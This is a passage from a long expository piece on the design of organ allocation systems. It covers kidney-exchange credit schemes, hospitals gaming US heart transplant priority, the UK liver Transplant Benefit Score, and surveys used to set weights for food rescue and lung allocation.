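Credit schemes reward a hospital for entering easy pairs without determining where its donors' kidneys go. An exchange usually has many hard pairs competing for a few easy ones, so it can often choose which hospital's hard pair gets a kidney without changing the total number of transplants. It can use that choice to reward a hospital later for an easy pair entered today.

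In 2015, Chen Hajaj and co-authors proposed a scheme in which hospitals earn credit for the pairs they report, and the exchange uses that credit to choose between plans with the same number of transplants. The impossibility result applies to a single match run, but under this scheme a hospital that gets fewer transplants in one run can make up the difference in later ones. However, Agarwal and colleagues point out that the scheme rewards hospitals for the number of pairs they enter rather than for the extra transplants those pairs make possible, so a hard-to-match pair that adds no transplants earns as much credit as an easy one.

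Their own proposal uses the points in the last column of the table. A hospital's balance rises by 0.52 when one of its easy pairs gets a transplant and falls by 0.91 when one of its hard pairs, a type O patient with a non-O donor, gets one. Two easy-pair transplants therefore earn enough points for one hard-pair transplant. Hospitals earn points only after a transplant takes place, because points for entering pairs would tempt them to register people with no intention of going ahead.

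The proposal leaves practical questions open, including how far into debt a hospital may go. A strict limit gives hospitals a stronger reason to contribute but can block worthwhile transplants. The values would also need updating as the pool changed, and frequent updates would make the scheme harder to follow. Agarwal and colleagues cite Feeding America's shares as a precedent.

### The National Kidney Registry's version

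By April 2015, the National Kidney Registry was running a credit scheme called Center Liquidity Contribution. Hospitals earned credit by entering non-directed donors and pairs with useful blood types, and credit brought their patients more match offers. Its *Paired Exchange Results Quarterly Report* (2017) states that no matchable pair had waited over a year at a hospital with a positive score. This is weak evidence that the scheme worked, because hospitals got positive scores by entering easy pairs, which tend to match quickly under any rule.

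Hospitals could build up large negative credit balances. Of the 29 balances listed in the National Kidney Registry's *Quarterly Report Q4 Results 2020* (2021), 13 were positive and 15 were negative. They ranged from 15,880 at the University of Minnesota to −14,830 at Mount Sinai. As far as Agarwal and colleagues knew, the Registry did not base credits on the extra transplants a hospital enabled.

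The Registry keeps a separate account of chains. It has given priority for a chain's last kidney to patients without a donor if their hospital had supplied more non-directed donors than it had received chain-ending kidneys. The National Kidney Registry's undated *Member Center Requirements* prohibit hospitals from running a deficit in "Net Chains Started". The requirements do not mention liquidity scores, and it is unclear whether the Registry still uses them.

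The National Kidney Registry now also appeals to patients directly. A *compatible pair* is one whose donor could give to the patient without an exchange, but the patient may get a better-matched kidney by joining. The registry's *Kidney Matching Tips* puts the chance of finding a closely matched donor within one to three months at about 95%. Transplants for compatible pairs rose from 3 in 2013 to 27 in 2016, and the National Kidney Registry (2024) reported that enrolment was still growing and was shortening waits for incompatible pairs. Some donors give a kidney in return for a voucher, which gives a chosen person priority for a kidney later. These offers give patients a reason to join even when their hospital has none, although the hospital still has to take part.

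Participation has risen. Between 2012 and 2014, 68 hospitals used the Registry, and by April 2025 it had more than 100 members (National Kidney Registry, 2025). By the Registry's own count, its share of US exchange transplants grew from 54% in 2014 to 68% in 2019. Agarwal and colleagues counted more exchanges in total and put the 2014 share at 33%, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

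The National Kidney Registry reports 1,744 transplants in 2024, and the total since 2008 had passed 11,000 by October 2025, according to *U.S. Government Cost Savings Driven by the National Kidney Registry* (Shannon, Fleming and Fonk, 2025). These totals are not comparable with the earlier counts of exchange transplants, because the Registry now includes vouchers and some direct donations. They also do not measure how many easy pairs hospitals still match internally. A better measure would be how often internal exchanges still give type O kidneys to patients with other blood types, but Agarwal and colleagues' figures for that stop in 2014.

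## Deceased-donor hearts and livers: a gamed priority rule and a flawed benefit score

A kidney exchange chooses a set of transplants at once from a pool of living donors. Organs from deceased donors arrive one at a time and last only hours, so they need a different system. When a heart or liver becomes available, software ranks the compatible patients, and staff offer the organ to the first patient's hospital. If that hospital declines, they move down the list. The objective is therefore built into the ranking rule.

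Hospitals in the United States could move heart patients up the waiting list by changing their treatment. The United Kingdom's liver list disadvantaged younger patients without anyone gaming it.

### Ranking heart patients by their devices

In 2018 OPTN replaced its three levels of urgency for adult heart patients with six. A patient's level, or *status*, is a proxy for how soon they are likely to die without a transplant, and depends partly on the device that supports their heart. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of the change. A balloon pump, which doctors thread into the aorta to help the heart move blood, puts a patient in status 2, the second-highest level. A durable left ventricular assist device, an implanted pump meant for longer use, puts a patient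 in status 4, a lower priority than these patients had under the old rule.

After the change, the share of patients supported by a balloon pump before transplant rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. The pump can reduce the blood supply to abdominal organs, and studies have linked longer use to bleeding. Hospitals have since shifted towards a newer type of temporary pump, but they still have an incentive to choose a device for the priority it brings.

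These figures do not show how many of the pumps were unnecessary. Part of the rise may be automatic, because a rule that moves balloon-pump patients up the list increases their share of transplants even if no doctor treats anyone differently. To measure gaming, researchers would have to check whether equally ill patients got pumps more often after 2018 than before.

Hospitals can also influence waiting time. Among patients with the same status, the rule ranks those who have waited longest first, so a hospital has a reason to list patients before they need a transplant. The sickest patients have no time to build up priority. Among the most urgent candidates from 2010 to 2024, the median time to transplant was 26 days and the median time to death was 36 days. Nearly 14% of the deaths occurred within a week of listing.

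### Strategic classification and its remedies

Computer scientists study this problem as *strategic classification*, in which people accept some loss to alter the inputs to a decision rule and get across a threshold. Suppose urgency runs from 0 to 100, patients at 70 or above get priority, and priority gives a patient 15 units of benefit. If each point of false urgency takes away one unit through the risk of unneeded treatment, doctors have a reason to inflate the urgency of every patient between 55 and 70.

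A designer who expected this could raise the threshold to 85. Only patients whose true urgency is above 70 would then gain by reaching it, so priority would again go to the intended group. But patients between 70 and 85 would have to accept unneeded treatment to get the priority they were meant to have, and would lose it if their doctors refused to game the rule.

A statistical model trained on past records has a similar weakness. It learns how device use predicted death under the old rule, and that relationship changes once doctors start choosing devices to raise their patients' priority. Designers often respond by retraining the model each time behaviour changes, but repeated retraining converges on a stable model only under certain assumptions.

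Anagnostides and colleagues recommend relying less on inputs that hospitals can alter, such as devices and waiting time, and more on features that put a patient in danger. But many patients have a pump because they are very ill, so a rule that ignored pumps would discard information about urgency.

They also favour smoother scores. OPTN already ranks lung patients by a continuous score, a weighted total of several attributes, and is considering the same approach for hearts. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports that OPTN develops the heart weights partly by surveying the transplant community, and that they were still not final in early 2026. With a continuous score, a small change in treatment no longer produces a large jump in priority. Hospitals near a boundary would gain less from gaming,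 but they could still raise a patient's priority somewhat through any input they control.

Zilberstein and colleagues propose going further by letting software learn the ranking. Like FutureMatch, their system adjusts the value of each match for what later patients would lose by it. In simulations, it gained 95% of the life-years that an optimizer with perfect knowledge of future donors could have. However, the simulations used historical patient records, and the researchers left hospitals' incentives to future work. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform if hospitals learned which inputs raised a patient's rank.

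The third remedy is a random audit. OPTN already requires doctors to justify a device with physiological measurements, but Anagnostides and colleagues think the requirement leaves too much room for gaming. They would have a board review a random sample of cases and penalize hospitals for devices it finds unjustified. Suppose again that priority is worth 15 units, that an unneeded pump harms the patient by 5, and that the board reviews one case in ten. The net gain from gaming is 10, so the penalty must exceed 100 to deter it.

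Large penalties can discourage justified treatment when reviewers make mistakes. If a doctor has good reasons for using a pump but sees a one-in-five chance that the board would disagree if it reviewed the case, a penalty of 100 units becomes an expected penalty of 2 units. For a borderline patient, that could be enough to make the doctor withhold a pump the patient needs. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that badly designed audits could have unintended consequences.

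Some doctors would object to calling these upgrades gaming. Six levels cannot capture everything an experienced clinician notices, so a doctor who moves a patient up may be correcting a crude rule. The data give this argument some support. Among the most urgent candidates who died, the middle half died between 13 and 118 days after listing, so a single status covers patients in very different degrees of danger.

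But each upgrade also moves other patients down, and the doctor who makes it has usually examined only the patient being moved up. If doctors were correcting the rule, patients with discretionary pumps should be about as likely to die without a transplant as others in status 2, and less likely if doctors were gaming it.

### Going around the list

Even a perfect ranking has no effect if staff do not follow it. In the United States, regional *organ procurement organizations* recover organs from deceased donors and offer them to hospitals using a ranked list of patients. The list can contain hundreds of patients, and the organ deteriorates with each delay caused by a refusal. When an organization judges that an organ might go to waste, it may skip the list and offer the organ to several hospitals at once or directly to one of them, which is called *out-of-sequence allocation*.

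Bypassing the waiting list was once rare, at around 1% of placements. By 2023 the rate had reached about 19% for all organs together. For kidneys, it rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023. The practice was less common for hearts but was also increasing. Anagnostides and colleagues link the increase to federal monitoring of wasted organs, which began in 2021 and gave procurement organizations more reason to place every organ quickly. Placing an organ out of sequence takes less work than making offers one by one. The patients who benefited tended to be more affluent.

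The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. The American Society of Nephrology (2026), which represents US kidney specialists, attributes the practice partly to a matching system that had become too slow. Anagnostides and colleagues reply that the number of discarded organs also rose, which casts doubt on whether skipping the list was needed to prevent waste. That evidence is ambiguous because discards and rushed placements would both rise if organizations responded to the monitoring by recovering more organs of doubtful quality.

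The federal government began scrutinizing out-of-sequence allocation in 2025, and the system-wide rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026. Such a fast drop suggests that organizations had more choice about bypassing the list than they had implied. It does not show that patients are better off, because that depends on how many organs spoiled while staff worked down the list.

Anagnostides and colleagues would replace discretion with a fixed trigger, such as a limit on how long an organ has been without a blood supply. The UK already has a fixed trigger for livers. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), once a liver has been declined for seven named patients because of the donor or the organ, staff offer it to every transplant centre at the same time. If several centres accept, the liver goes to the one ranked highest originally, so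 staff can place it quickly without choosing which hospital to favour.

US rules let patients improve their chances by registering at more than one hospital. Only 2.16% of adult heart candidates did so between 2010 and 2024, but 80% of them received a transplant, compared with 73% of the others. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second registration, because these patients could also afford repeated evaluations and fast travel. They often had a higher urgency status than other candidates, yet a smaller share of them died waiting.

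The American Society of Nephrology credits the 2020 federal standards for procurement organizations with helping to increase organ recovery and transplants. But the organizations also recovered substantially more pancreases for research, which raised concerns that they were improving their scores without helping patients who needed transplants. In 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which certifies the organizations, proposed counting a pancreas used for islet-cell research as a donation but excluding it from the transplant rate.

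The rules are still changing. Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reports that a Florida judge has cleared a new federal rule meant to remove poorly performing organizations. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reports that OPTN's board approved two policies in November 2026 on patient safety and on the treatment of donors' families. Neither policy changes the order in which patients receive offers.

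### Ratings that may reward refusals

Hospitals can decline any organ, and US hospitals have a reason to be cautious. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients publicly rates them twice a year on three measures: deaths on the waiting list, the rate of transplants, and the proportion of transplanted organs that survive for one year. A hospital with a poor rating can lose its insurance contracts or even its certification.

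The American Society of Nephrology notes that one-year survival exceeds 90% at most kidney programs, so a small change can affect a program's standing. If a hospital performs 20 transplants a year, one more failure lowers its survival rate by five percentage points. An imperfect kidney may still be better for a patient than staying on dialysis. The registry adjusts its ratings for risk, but Anagnostides and colleagues say it is unclear whether the adjustment is large enough to make hospitals indifferent between easy and difficult cases.

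They looked for signs of this caution in US heart data from 2010 to 2024. The registry's reporting periods close in April and October. Hospitals accepted a higher proportion of offers and performed more transplants in May, just after the April deadline, as expected if they were postponing risky operations until a new period began. The increase was statistically significant but small, and hospitals accepted fewer than 1% of offers throughout the year. Anagnostides and colleagues say a causal claim needs further analysis. One test would be to move the deadline and see whether the peak moved with it.

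The evidence on removals from the list is weaker still. Hospitals have a reason to remove deteriorating patients, so that their deaths do not count against the hospital's waiting-list record. About 20% of heart candidates left the list for reasons other than a transplant or death. Hospitals described more than a third of these as too sick for a transplant, and some certainly were. Nearly a third were recorded only as "Other", so the records do not show what happened to them. Hospitals can also decline to list risky patients, which leaves no trace in the national data.

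Anagnostides and colleagues suggest continuous monitoring, which would remove the deadlines. They also suggest credits for hospitals that accept more offers, similar to those researchers have proposed for kidney exchange. The credits would need careful design because some refusals correct a poor ranking, as may happen when a hospital turns down an organ for a patient who would do badly with it.

### The UK's benefit score for livers

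Zilberstein and colleagues judge heart allocation by the life-years gained from transplants. The UK has used a version of that goal for livers since March 2018. In 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) set up a working group to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared giving priority to the patients in greatest need, those who would live longest after a transplant, or those whose lives a transplant would extend the most. The third option reduced deaths and increased total life-years the most.

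NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021, defines the resulting Transplant Benefit Score:

score = (expected survival over five years with this liver) − (expected survival over five years on the waiting list).

The software recalculates the score for each liver, using 16 characteristics of the patient and 6 of the donor. After considering more urgent groups, it ranks eligible patients from highest score to lowest. The score applies only to livers from donors who died by brain-death criteria. When a donor died after loss of circulation, hospitals in the donor's region choose the recipient.

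Most of the patient's characteristics, such as age, blood chemistry and tumour size, are harder to manipulate than the choice of heart pump. One exception was whether the patient was in hospital, since doctors control admissions. In May 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant set the weight on that factor to zero in its models for patients without cancer, which removed one possible way to game the score, whether or not that was the aim.

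### What a five-year limit hides

The five-year limit causes problems even if every input is accurate. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old are waiting for the same liver, and each would have an 83% chance of surviving five years with it, the average for planned adult transplants in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025*. Without a transplant, the younger patient's chance is 30% and the older one's is 20%. Assume the risk of death is constant within those five years and, without a transplant, stays constant afterwards. With a transplant, the younger patient would live another 25 years on average and the older one another 12.

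| Expected years of life | 30-year-old | 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Next five years, without one | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| **Gain within five years** | **1.7** | **2.1** |
| Whole life, with a transplant | 25.0 | 12.0 |
| Whole life, without one | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| **Gain over whole life** | **20.8** | **8.9** |

The 60-year-old ranks first, although the 30-year-old would gain more than twice as many years. The score counts the younger patient's lower risk of dying soon but leaves out the decades after year five, so no patient can score more than five years.

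*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) found that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients, equalized death rates across ages and reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven groups, patient charities cite a more troubling result from the same analysis. Some older patients whose disease was too mild to meet the UK's minimum for listing had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease.

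The five-year limit may not explain all of that. The model also predicts how long each patient would survive without a transplant, and if it overestimates the risk to older patients with mild disease, extending the limit would not correct the error. NHSBT would need to check those predictions separately.

A lifetime horizon would be harder to estimate and would favour younger patients, which is a moral choice. Someone who thinks a 60-year-old has as strong a claim to the next five years as a younger patient could defend the present five-year limit. But the charities say NHSBT chose that limit because longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began, so the available data determined how much a young patient's later life counts. NHSBT could now test several horizons and publish how each would change who receives a liver.

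Survival is also an incomplete measure of need, however long the period measured. The charities' statement includes patients who could no longer work, or who could hardly sleep because of constant itching. NHSBT partly allows for this by using waiting time instead of the score to rank certain patients whose condition the usual measures of liver failure don't capture. For each liver that reaches the main adult list, the software randomly selects either this group, with a probability of 10%, or the scored list, with a probability of 90%. These percentages reflect the group's share of new registrations, and the benefit score can't change them.

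### Cancer patients and missing data

NHSBT's monitoring committee also noticed that patients with liver cancer were receiving few offers. The score uses separate survival models for patients with and without cancer. The original cancer model was based on 660 registrations, compared with 3,859 for the other. There was little data for either model on people who wait a long time, because most patients receive a transplant, die or leave the list within two and a half years, yet the score requires an estimate of survival over five years.

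The patients who remain on the list are also unrepresentative, because before 2018 hospitals generally gave livers to those in greatest need. They were in less danger than the patients who received transplants, so a simple analysis would overestimate how long patients survive without one. NHSBT's statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to people who stayed on the list even though similar patients had usually received a transplant. The correction made the estimates less precise.

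Survival varied with the year patients joined the list, so the statisticians also had to choose a year to represent new patients. They originally used 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. When they later reviewed the model, they found that the predicted survival curve depended greatly on this choice. They compared 14 versions of the scheme in simulations, moved new patients to the most recent group of years, and filled in the missing part of the curve using other registries. NHSBT updated the score in October 2022.

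In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia and several other outside researchers described output from the algorithm as "implausible" and called for transparency. The charities cite that letter and a follow-up when they refer to an unintended consequence for cancer patients. In April 2025 the charities were still asking whether NHSBT's adjustment had worked.

Even an accurate benefit score might rank many cancer patients low, so the small number of offers they receive doesn't by itself prove that the score is wrong. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* used a single model for both groups, which avoids differences that arise only because two models have different data. At the same level of liver failure, cancer patients usually gained more from a transplant than other patients. But most of them received transplants while their livers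 still worked fairly well, so they gained less over five years, up to about 2 years of survival compared with about 2.5 to 3.5 for most others.

### NHS Blood and Transplant's defence, and the review

The fullest published defence of the scheme is its own evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). It reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and survival after transplant did not worsen. It concludes that the scheme met its objectives, and adds that NHSBT investigates signs that the scheme may be disadvantaging some patients.

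This evidence is weaker for the score than for the scheme as a whole. The evaluation compares results before and after 2018, when the UK also moved from largely regional to national sharing of these livers, which alone could have reduced deaths. It also doesn't contradict Attia and colleagues, who found fewer short-term deaths too. The total can improve while younger patients wait longer, and the working group's instructions covered only totals.

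NHSBT began a formal review of the scheme after five years. According to British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the review would determine whether to keep or change the scheme, with NHSBT's senior managers making the final decisions. PSC Support, which represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease that often begins in early adulthood, responded to a draft report in September 2025. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the draft recommended replacing the benefit calculation with a simpler score based on need, including both quality of life and risk of death. Age would no longer enter the score unadjusted. Patients with certain diagnoses would receive standard extra points, and patients could appeal against their priority.

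Switching to a need-based score would change the objective. The present score is survival with a transplant minus survival without one, while a need-based score focuses on what happens without a transplant. The switch could help young patients by removing the five-year benefit calculation, but it could also direct livers to people who would gain little from them. PSC Support backs the change only if NHSBT adjusts the score for factors beyond liver failure, and notes that nobody has yet validated a suitable measure of quality of life for this purpose.

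The charity wants hospitals to keep choosing who receives livers from donors who died after their circulation stopped. Doctors have used that freedom to help patients whom the national score disadvantages. As with heart pumps, doctors' discretion can correct a crude rule, but with these livers it applies to a defined part of the supply and doesn't require giving anyone an unneeded treatment.

The policy in force since October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. Late that year, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) said its statisticians were still helping to evaluate and implement changes arising from the review. PSC Support complained that some adjustments agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years, and called for better computer systems so that NHSBT could act on such decisions quickly.

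NHSBT has moved faster on hearts. On 2 December 2026 it announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). The old rule placed children behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older. Doctors and families had objected that children were waiting five times as long.

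## Asking people to set the weights: food rescue, kidneys and lungs

NHSBT raised children's priority for adult hearts after doctors and families objected to the old rule. An organization can also ask people about their priorities before it writes a rule. Researchers call this *elicitation*. People compare options, rank them or vote, and software or a committee converts their answers into weights. A food charity in Pittsburgh, a group of kidney-exchange researchers and OPTN have each tried this, and they gave the answers very different amounts of influence.

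### Models that vote on each delivery

412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, sends volunteers to collect surplus food from businesses and take it to organizations such as pantries and shelters. A dispatcher chooses which organization gets each donation. Choosing the nearest one saves the volunteer time, but one across town may need the food more. *WeBuildAI*, a 2019 paper by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes a system they designed to let the people involved settle that trade-off.

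A small group of donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff took part. They first helped choose the factors that should count, such as travel time, the poverty rate in a recipient's area, and how long ago it last received food. Each participant then compared pairs of hypothetical recipients, and software fitted a formula to that person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. They then picked whichever of the two represented them better, and most picked the fitted formula.

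When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by a voting rule called the Borda count. With three recipients, the one a model ranks first gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none. Suppose two models rank a nearby soup kitchen first, a pantry in a poor district second and a shelter third. A third model ranks the shelter first, then the pantry, then the kitchen, and a fourth ranks the pantry first, then the shelter, then the kitchen. The kitchen has the most first places but only four points, while the pantry has five and ranks first overall. The dispatcher sees a short list of the highest-scoring recipients and makes the final choice.

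The participants also had to decide how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave nearly half the weight to 412 Food Rescue's staff and the least to donors. So even when people are asked to set the weights, someone still has to decide how much different people's answers count.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on past donations. Compared with the dispatchers' actual choices, it would have sent more food to organizations in areas with higher poverty, lower incomes and worse access to food, without making the average trip longer. This suggests that dispatchers had been overlooking recipients who were both needy and close. But a test on past donations can't show whether those organizations would have accepted the food, or how people would behave once they knew the rules. For example, a pantry far from most donors could gain by building a model that ignored travel time.

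It is unclear whether the voting system went on to direct everyday deliveries. Later published work with 412 Food Rescue dealt with a different decision, how to match volunteers with deliveries.

### Public opinion as a tie-breaker

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, gave people's answers a narrower role. They first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name attributes that a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Age received 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had used age as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, received 53 in favour and 5 against, and general health received 44 and 9. Whether a patient had dependents had only 18 in favour, so the researchers kept just the first three attributes.

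They then asked 289 other people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk little or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. Every respondent judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight resulting profiles, for 8,092 choices in total.

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | How often chosen | Score |
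|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One a month | No | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | One a month | Yes | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five a day | No | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | One a month | No | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five a day | Yes | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | One a month | Yes | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five a day | No | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five a day | Yes | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. If profiles i and j have scores pᵢ and pⱼ, the model estimates the probability that a respondent prefers i as

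pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The first profile should therefore be chosen over the second 1/1.236, or 81%, of the time. That could happen even if nearly everyone preferred the first patient by only a little, so it does not mean that respondents thought saving that patient was four times as important.

If an exchange used the scores as ordinary weights, its optimizer would give up four transplants for patients with the second profile to secure one for a patient with the first. Freedman and colleagues had not asked anyone about such trades, so they used the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q. It then picks the plan with the highest total score among those with Q transplants.

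In simulations of five years of daily matching, the exchange matched about 62% of pairs whether or not it used the scores, which only break ties. When it used them, patients with the top profile matched nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, since the others usually find a match anyway. Tie-breaking can therefore determine whether a patient in a hard-to-match pair gets a kidney.

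The exact scores hardly mattered. When the researchers kept the order of the profiles but replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, nearly the same patients matched. OPTN had found something similar when it replayed its own match runs with much larger and smaller bonuses for sensitized patients. The finding depends on using the scores only to break ties. If a high score could outweigh an additional transplant, the size of the gaps between scores would matter a great deal.

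Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. The respondents were paid volunteers rather than patients or doctors, and nobody had told them the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. It is also unclear from the answers why respondents gave heavy drinkers lower priority. Some may have blamed the patients for their illness, while others may have expected the new kidney to fail sooner. A doctor could correct a mistaken belief about how long a kidney lasts, but not a judgment about blame.

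### Whether the answers hold

In most surveys, participants answer each question once. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler, Vijay Keswani and colleagues gave the same people the same choices between kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. Changes were more common when a choice was difficult or took longer.

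Random changes of this size would have little effect on a large group's ranking. If 60% of people favour one patient and everyone departs from their usual answer 15% of the time, 57% will still choose that patient. The gap between the patients shrinks, but their order stays the same. Random changes matter more for a system like WeBuildAI, which builds a separate model of each person from that person's answers alone.

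A second difficulty is that people may not reason by adding up points. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about how they would allocate kidneys. Participants valued the same attributes to different degrees and used rules of thumb to simplify hard choices. Some changed their minds, and some were unsure of their decisions. Suppose someone ignores age unless two patients are at least 20 years apart. No fixed weight per year of age describes that rule, though a weighted total might still predict most of the person's choices.

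### From a survey to lung points

OPTN used elicitation to help design a national policy for allocating lungs. Until 2023, it sorted lung candidates into groups, and those listed within 250 nautical miles of the donor came before everyone farther away. It then replaced the groups with *continuous distribution*, which gives each candidate a score of up to 100 points for each lung offer. The score is a weighted sum of the candidate's ratings on each attribute. Ratings range from 0 to 100, and the weights add up to 100%. For example, if urgency has a weight of 25%, a candidate with an urgency rating of 75.608 gets 18.902 points for it.

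To learn what weights people wanted, OPTN used the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s. Participants compare attributes two at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). For example, a respondent might consider urgency and survival after transplant equally important, and rate urgency 5 and survival 3 compared with a short distance from the donor. Each number in the table below compares the attribute in the row with the one in the column, so reversing a comparison changes a 5 to 1/5.

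| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.71 | 48% |
| Survival | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.44 | 41% |
| Distance | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 11% |

The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of the product of its three numbers. Dividing each mean by their total, 3.56, gives the weights. These answers are slightly inconsistent, since two equally important attributes should outrank distance by the same margin, but the method averages out the inconsistency.

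*Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that OPTN's exercise drew 196 people, of whom 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, a category that included relatives and donors. Participants spent an average of eight minutes on 16 comparisons. Many of the patients lived around Washington, DC, because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part, according to OPTN (2020). Staff told the committee that informed answers mattered more than a very large sample.

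The main results gave six groups of respondents equal weight. About eight tissue-matching laboratory professionals therefore counted as much as about 86 hospital professionals, so each laboratory professional's answer had roughly 11 times the weight of a hospital professional's. This prevented hospital staff from dominating the result, but it gave a few people considerable influence.

The table compares the survey with the weights that OPTN adopted, and with an estimate of the weights implicit in the old rule.

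| Attribute | Old rule (estimated) | Survey | From 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Age under 18 | 4%* | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Hard-to-match biology | 5% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Past living donor | – | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Distance | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

*For lungs from adult donors, the old rule favoured adults.

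The 81% for distance comes from comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and Alcorn notes that the figure would be far lower over more realistic distances. A weight means little unless people know the range of the attribute it applies to. Someone who says that urgency matters more than distance has not said how many extra miles a lung should travel to reach a slightly more urgent patient.

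### How the committee used the answers

OPTN's Lung Committee treated the survey as advice. Its members had taken the same exercise and favoured urgency over survival after transplant by about 75 to 25, whereas most groups of respondents weighted the two more equally. In October 2020, members discussed why the answers differed and prepared to take the exercise again. The committee then tested possible weights in simulations, as OPTN (2021) describes in its briefing to the board.

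With a 10% weight on distance and equal weights on urgency and survival, simulated deaths on the waiting list fell from 435 to 260. Giving urgency twice the weight of survival reduced them to 231. The committee still chose equal weights because, by OPTN's calculation, they saved the most lives when deaths in the two years after transplant were also counted.

The committee departed from the survey on other attributes. It gave past living donors 5% instead of 11% because very few of them ever need a lung, and a larger weight would have taken weight from some other group. It gave blood type 5%. A separate analysis by MIT researchers suggested that a weight above 10% would overcorrect, leaving patients with types A and AB worse off than those with types O and B.

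The board also read in the briefing that the community thought urgency and survival should each make up about a quarter of the score. Alcorn's figures, with the groups weighted equally, were 18% for urgency and 19% for survival. An administrator who reports the weights people chose should therefore publish them beside the adopted ones and explain each difference.

Respondents had no direct say in how candidates would earn points, although this involves moral judgments as important as the weights. The committee made the urgency curve rise steeply near death, reasoning that losing one day matters more to a patient with four days left than to one with 100. It made the curve for survival after transplant a straight line, so that every expected day of life counts the same.

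*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of lung allocation, reports that transplant rates rose and deaths on the waiting list fell in early national and multicentre analyses. These results support the policy as a whole, but they can't show that the survey's weights were better than others the committee might have chosen.

### The 2026 change to the distance weight

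In October 2025, HRSA reported that out-of-sequence lung placements had risen, and that the rise correlated with the introduction of the new score. The following month, OPTN's board voted, as an emergency action, to raise the weight on distance from 10% to 15% and cut every other weight in proportion. The change took effect in May 2026. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* says the change should shorten journeys, simplify logistics and improve compliance, but will not eliminate out-of-sequence placements.

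Distance gained five percentage points of weight while every other attribute lost some, so distance now counts 59% more relative to each of them. If two candidates are identical except that one is more urgent and the other is closer to the donor, the change favors the closer one.

| | Urgency rating | Distance rating | Points at 10% | Points at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More urgent candidate | 80 | 40 | 20.0 + 4.0 = 24.0 | 18.9 + 6.0 = 24.9 |
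| Closer candidate | 60 | 80 | 15.0 + 8.0 = 23.0 | 14.2 + 12.0 = 26.2 |

The lung would have gone to the more urgent candidate before the change and would go to the closer one after it. The example leaves out the board's other change, a new formula for converting miles into ratings. Lung program directors in California and Washington, who oppose the policy, say the new formula penalizes distance more steeply.

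The Lung Committee had unanimously opposed the change. In a letter supported by 17 other patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) argued that the problem of lungs being placed out of sequence had largely resolved itself, and that modelling showed more deaths on the waiting list, particularly among hard-to-match patients. The foundation said the International Society for Heart & Lung Transplantation had also criticized the lack of evidence and the use of the emergency procedure. OPTN (2026) scheduled public comment for within six months after the board's decision.

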